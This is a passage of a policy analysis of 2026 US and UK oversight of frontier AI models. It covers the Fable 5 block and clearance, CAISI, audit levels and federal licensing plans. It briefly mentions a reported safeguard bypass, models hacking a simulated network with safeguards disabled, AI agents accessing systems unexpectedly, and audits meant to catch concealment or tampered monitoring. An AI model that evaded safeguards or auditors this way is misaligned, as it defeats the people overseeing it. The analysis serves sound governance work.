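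Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The timing makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If that request came before the letter, officials had at least tried a milder option first.

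### What Anthropic showed to get the models back

After 12 June, the burden of proof was on Anthropic. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence.

Anthropic first tested whether the Amazon method had revealed anything special about Fable 5. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers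 agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

Even with 99% of attempts blocked, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. Anthropic's answer is that it monitors for repeated misuse and believes the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the method in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests from customers.

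If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, as CAISI concluded, it is hard to see what technical finding justified the block. Perhaps CAISI's researchers reached that view only after two weeks of work, in which case the suspension produced useful information. Outsiders cannot check, because the verdict comes from Anthropic's announcement and not from a CAISI report.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models.

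Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models, staff to work with them, and a "significant compute allocation". A small testing centre probably needs that help, but relying on a company's computers and engineers may make it harder to rule against that company.

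Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. AI researchers use "alignment" to describe whether a model does what people intend. Lutnick apparently meant agreement among government departments, which is different from showing that the model is safe.

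### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to delay GPT-5.6 before anyone outside the company had complained about it. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

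OpenAI complied two days later. It said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration later approved the model.

Officially, the White House still did not approve releases. The June order stated that it created no permitting requirement, and OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, and both OpenAI and that competitor had filed to go public. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a request.

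The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. They finished on time, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Less than three weeks later, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with AI companies.

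The government could have stated how much help with hacking was too much, how sure its testers had to be, and how long a decision would take, without publishing its tests or a detailed list of what worries the NSA. It is reasonable to keep those secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and the list might be useful to an attacker.

### CAISI as a certifier

CAISI was the obvious body to make these judgements. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

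CAISI played a small role in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to block Anthropic's models to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Wiles, Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently made little difference. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

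CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or make anyone act on its findings. Some of its staff are highly regarded, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But they do not necessarily have access to the classified information that other agencies use to assess cyber threats.

It also has little money. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The difference probably comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that only Transformer counts. Both reports imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

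Its leaders have changed often:

- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left soon after Trump took office in January 2025 and then joined Anthropic.
- Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, got the job in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days.
- Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned after a few months.
- The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since been acting director.

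The White House could reasonably have worried about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models, because staff moving between a certifier and an industry is a common way for the industry to capture the certifier. Administration officials told reporters only that nobody had informed them of the appointment, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Whatever the reason, the removal showed later directors that the White House could dismiss them within a week.

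In May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June, the month the government first blocked a model, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, when independent findings would have been most useful to the public. By August members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped.

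In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

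Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible, since in June CAISI knew about the models but had little say in the decision. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. The ban on publishing makes that danger worse, because if only the officials who make a decision can read the test results, nobody else can tell whether the officials followed them.

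### The British comparison

UK AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Like CAISI, it can't block a model, but it has more money, works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and has continued to publish. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. This is imperfect evidence about the quality of their work, because companies choose what to include and CAISI's findings may be secret.

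In December 2026 UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reported that the two OpenAI models each broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability, the highest level in the company's framework.

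This report lets outsiders weigh the setup error, which they could not do with a summary from the developer. But the finding agreed with an assessment OpenAI had already made against its own commercial interest. A harder test of UK AISI's independence would be a case where a company called its model safe and the institute disagreed. The experiment also tested the models without safeguards, so it can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

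### The case for quick discretion

The US government applied a different burden of proof when it blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than when it cleared them.

| Question | The block on 12 June | The clearance on 26 and 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to produce evidence? | The government, which relied on Amazon's report | Anthropic |
| What did they have to show? | A risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | "Appropriate safeguards", including a fix for the reported bypass |
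| How strong did the evidence have to be? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who judged it? | The commerce secretary, amid lobbying by officials and companies | The commerce secretary, after tests by CAISI |
| What happened meanwhile? | The models stayed on sale until the letter arrived | Both stayed offline, except that selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks |

The best argument for acting this way is speed. The warning, block, repair and clearance all happened in under three weeks, while the Environmental Protection Agency often takes more than six months to review one new chemical. A hacking tool could cause damage long before a formal hearing began.

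Blocking a model can also be the right decision even if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose officials thought that leaving Fable 5 online for 18 days carried a 5% chance of an attack costing $40 billion. The expected loss would be $2 billion, enough to justify a suspension that cost customers $1 billion, even though 19 out of 20 such suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary. Officials could not know on 12 June that weaker models would match everything in Amazon's demonstration, and they had little reason to take Anthropic's word for it.

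The same calculation shows why the power needs limits. If tests lowered the estimated chance of an attack to 1%, the expected loss would be $400 million, and a suspension of the same length would no longer be worth its cost. Someone has to repeat the calculation as evidence arrives, but Lutnick had no deadline for doing so, and Anthropic had no right to make him. Anthropic got its models back partly because it was large enough to hold daily meetings with the government, which a small developer might not have managed.

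A secret standard also does little to influence what companies do beforehand. Developers might have strengthened their safeguards before release if they had known which kinds of bypass would lead to a block. They learned instead that approval before a release might not last three days, and that it helps to stay on good terms with officials. If the government might use evidence of a bypass to shut down a product, its developer has less reason to share that evidence, and competitors have more reason to report the bypass.

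The government could have acted just as quickly with much less secrecy. It could have kept the power to block a model within hours, but given written reasons within a few days and let the order lapse after two weeks unless officials could show an independent reviewer that the danger was real. Anthropic would still have gone offline on 12 June, but by 26 June the Commerce Department would have had to defend the block with evidence instead of waiting for Anthropic to satisfy the department.

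## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers, 2023 to December 2026

When the Commerce Department blocked and then cleared Anthropic's models, one official judged the evidence by a standard he never published. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result when it judges its own models. Several plans would give at least part of this judgment to an outsider, such as a licensed private firm, an insurer or an international agency. They differ on who chooses and pays the outsider, what it may see, what standard it applies, what follows a failed assessment, and what happens if it never reaches a decision.

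### Private regulators with public goals

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. Government would decide what outcomes the regulators must achieve, and companies would have to hire one but could choose which. They argue that legislators lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves do not answer to voters.

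Suppose the government allows self-driving cars at most one death per 200 million miles. One private regulator might test every software update, while another might require a monitoring device in each car. If the cars under one regulator travel ten billion miles a year, the limit allows about 50 deaths. If there were 100 deaths that year, the regulator would clearly be failing, and the government could revoke its licence.

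The threat of a regulator losing its licence is the main protection against capture, because companies would otherwise tend to pick the most lenient regulator, as banks did with rating agencies. But the threat works only if failures are frequent enough to show which regulators are careless. Suppose the limit for an AI catastrophe is a one in 10,000 chance per year, and a careless regulator lets the risk reach one in 100. That regulator would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods rather than its record, which takes much of the expertise that legislators lack.

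Delay is less of a problem, since a private regulator that never reached a decision would lose its customers to a faster one. Delay could still occur at the licensing stage, because no company can comply if the government finds that no applicant deserves a licence.

### What an auditor could conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and practices. It found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators typically tested a model once, although companies often updated it afterwards, and focused far more on models than on how companies made decisions. Some developers did not name the evaluators they used.

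The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
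| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, full safety cases, staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rules for this release | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the supply of chips |
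| 4, very high | Permanent; tamper-evident records, checks on chips, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography |

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. At level 4, an auditor could be almost certain that a company's safeguards were poor.

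The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. An auditor who sees only a sample can miss even carelessness. If a company broke its own rules in five of 100 decisions, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 58% chance of missing all five.

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

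They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. Money is therefore not the main obstacle for large developers.

Auditors can also correctly assess what they examine but misjudge the company as a whole. The public version of a model may have good safeguards while employees use a more capable version with fewer. Filters on a public service offer no protection if someone steals the model's files and runs them elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

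An auditor paid by the company it audits may hope for repeat business, so banning fees that depend on the result is not enough. In financial auditing, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies, so the proposal bars lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and asks the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

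Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, so missing evidence counts against the company. A new oversight body, with standards approved by government, could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or help to insure them, and would probably benefit from more auditing. Still, the paper acknowledges that a basic audit can establish little.

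The risk of delay comes from keeping audits up to date. Brundage and colleagues sensibly want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when a company makes an important change, but a level 2 audit takes months and developers replace their leading models every few months. If a law made release depend on a current certificate, a company might rarely have one. Automatic monitoring and shorter reviews after each change could reduce the problem.

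### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

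The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
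- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a reasonable aim after a year in which several AI agents accessed systems unexpectedly. But each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company met them without assessing whether they were adequate.

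Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the results or to hold back a model after a bad report. An auditor who never reached a conclusion therefore would not delay anything, and the accord could fail without anyone outside the companies noticing.

Avani Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to check safety controls the firm helped design. Another developer might hire a more independent auditor with a wider remit, and both would have kept the same promise. Her remedies, which include accreditation and minimum qualifications, should be treated with caution because her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance services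 and could gain business from stricter requirements for auditors. But the gap she describes is real, and the polluting plants in Gujarat are an example of the problems that can arise when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Three federal plans from June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of Congress each published a plan for a federal law. The plans differ widely on who can stop a release.

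OpenAI would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same name, objects that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. The deadline also removes the check when CAISI is busiest. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year, half of the models would go on sale without one. The 1938 drug law had a similar default. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, which would allow a short delay but not a permanent one.

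OpenAI's plan could allow regulatory capture because CAISI would develop its methods for measuring AI-driven AI research with the companies and rely partly on data they supplied. Some of this dependence is unavoidable because the companies have most of the expertise. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. OpenAI also wants yearly audits by private firms, but Khan thinks that with only about five leading developers, government examiners might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent.

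Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposes mandatory testing modelled on aviation. The government could block the release of a system that failed, or reverse a release that had already happened. This would close the largest gap in OpenAI's plan, since publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophe. It would also make political capture more dangerous, because a government that can dismiss a CAISI director after four days could block releases by a company it disliked. A strict test might also keep out smaller competitors, as Peltzman argued about drug approval.

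If an agency can block a model from going on sale, the most important detail is what happens when the agency misses its deadline to decide. An underfunded agency will let dangerous models through if they may be sold once the deadline passes, and could hold back safe ones for years if they must wait for a decision.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by CAISI. Large developers would have to retain one and undergo an audit every six months. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, it would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it.

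The draft defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is close to the D / (D + B) rule and has some odd results. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion filter that halved the risk would save an expected $50 billion. The British ALARP rule would require that filter, but the draft's definition, read literally, would not. Verifiers would also have to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model, which safety auditors are not trained to do.

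A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports. The draft has no similar penalty for ignoring a verifier's recommendations. The developer would have to report what action, "if any", it had taken on them, although CAISI could write rules making some corrections compulsory. If a breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer it to the Attorney General within seven days.

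The protections against capture are mixed. CAISI could order a second audit to check the first, and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would choose the verifier. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

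The draft does not require approval before release, so a model could go on the market even if its verifier never finished its work. Delay is more likely in licensing. Before CAISI could license a verifier, it would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection. A director who took "ensure" literally might license nobody, and developers would then be required to get audits that no one could legally perform.

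The verification rules would expire three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due after one year, leaving time for only about four rounds. During those three years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

### Compliance and adequacy

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to do more of the work itself. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It applies to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

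The plan separates compliance from adequacy, which other plans often combine. Compliance is whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and adequacy is whether that framework meets minimum standards set by the federal government. A developer with a lax framework could pass on compliance, as it could under the Illinois law, but fail on adequacy. ARI would let private verifiers help judge compliance but leave adequacy to the government alone, because judging adequacy means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

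Private verifiers would take on compliance work in three phases:

1. The government examines every covered developer itself.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. The developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another. The government still carries out a share of all examinations.

The change would happen separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and only once the government had certified that enough qualified verifiers existed. ARI accepts that this might never happen, in which case the government would keep doing the work. This avoids a problem in the Great American AI Act, under which a shortage of licensed verifiers could leave developers unable to comply.

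The safeguards against capture by industry are the strongest in any of these plans, and they resemble the changes that worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a government-run fund, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. If the developer's chosen verifier and the assigned one reached very different conclusions, the government would review both. Verifiers would also lose any protection from lawsuits once the system depended mainly on them.

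These safeguards do much less against political capture, since the government would set the standards, judge adequacy and accredit the verifiers. The main limit on the government's power is the emergency procedure. Named senior officials could order a developer to immediately stop training, using or selling a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A request would keep the order in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ended.

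Under this procedure, the order that took Anthropic's models offline on 12 June would have ended on 15 June unless officials had gone to court. To keep it in force, they would have needed "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". ARI does not define substantial evidence. If judges had applied the lenient test they use when reviewing an agency's findings, Amazon's report might have qualified. If they had applied the drug-law meaning, the government would have needed well-controlled studies, which nobody could have completed in 72 hours. The lenient test suits an emergency better, but it would not protect a developer much from an official who exaggerated a weak case.

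The plan is more likely to cause indefinite delay in ordinary disputes than in emergencies. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release should halt "until the dispute is resolved", but ARI sets no deadline for resolving it. A developer might have to prove that a safeguard would work against attackers nobody had yet encountered, and an official could stop the model just by remaining unconvinced. A deadline and a right to go to court, as in the emergency procedure, would remove most of this danger.

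Standards could also become too strict over time, because the government could never lower the public's margin of safety. It could still relax a technical rule if better science showed that the same margin was possible without it. That exception matters, since biologists relaxed their rules for recombinant DNA within a few years of writing them. But it would help little if the first margin had been stricter than the danger justified.

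The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part beforehand. Nine years is long enough to build expertise and collect evidence on whether the rules work. But the expiry date would do little to remedy delay, because a developer could lose its business long before the rules expired. A deadlocked Congress could also let the system lapse even if it was working well.

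### Insurers and scientific panels

Insurers have a better reason to be strict than auditors because they pay if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and that governments could require their AI suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This could work well for fairly common harms, such as faulty code or leaked data, because insurers would soon learn from claims which models were riskier.

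Insurance would work less well for catastrophes. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit, just as a developer has none to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. One disaster could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the loss.

Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. If insurance were compulsory and every insurer refused to offer it, the requirement would work as a ban. If insurance were optional, developers could proceed without cover, and nobody would have checked the model. Government could avoid both outcomes by acting as the insurer of last resort, but it would have to judge the risk itself.

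A scientific panel would have more expertise than an insurer but would not always be more independent, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Existing and proposed panels mostly advise. Under the EU's AI Act, independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the European Commission can then investigate. The Great American AI Act would let expert panels advise CAISI on which verifiers to license. The United Nations panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, summarises evidence and does not judge individual models.

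If a panel had to approve models, its voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose each of 12 members has a 95% chance of approving a safe model and a 30% chance of approving a dangerous one, and they judge independently. If all 12 must agree, the panel will approve only 54% of safe models. If seven votes are enough, it will approve nearly all safe models and about 4% of dangerous ones. Real experts would read the same test results and make some of the same mistakes, so the error rate under majority voting would probably be higher. An alert system avoids deadlock, but it puts the burden of proof on the experts who see a danger.

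### An international body and agreed capability limits

None of the national plans can stop a careless developer abroad. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict the release of models.

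Countries that distrust each other would need very strong evidence that nobody was cheating. Brundage and colleagues think checking an agreement between the United States and China might take a level 4 audit, because a sceptical government would not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high. Inspectors would need to examine chips for tampering and visit data centres at short notice. Companies and governments may resist because this access could reveal trade secrets or military work.

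An international body would be harder for one company to capture, but powerful countries could try to control it. If every major country had a veto, delay would be a serious risk, because a country that was behind in AI could refuse to approve a leading model simply to gain time. If approval needed only a majority, a country that lost the vote might leave. An agency that inspected and published its findings, and left approval to national governments, would be easier to set up but could do less.

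In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree among themselves on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the 2023 open letter did, but only at certain capability limits. If nobody could show adequate safeguards at one limit, the agreement would in effect ban development above it, while research on less capable models could continue. Indefinite delay would therefore do less damage than under a ban on all development. The risk of capture depends on who judges the safeguards. Developers that judged each other might be too lenient, hoping for the same treatment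 later, or might block a competitor to protect their own position.

Any such agreement also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. The measure is precise, and developers already calculate it.

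Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer could use it to make a model much better at hacking but no better at predicting text, and so stay under the limit. Direct tests of hacking or research ability would be harder to avoid in this way, although developers would have to keep replacing them as models improved.
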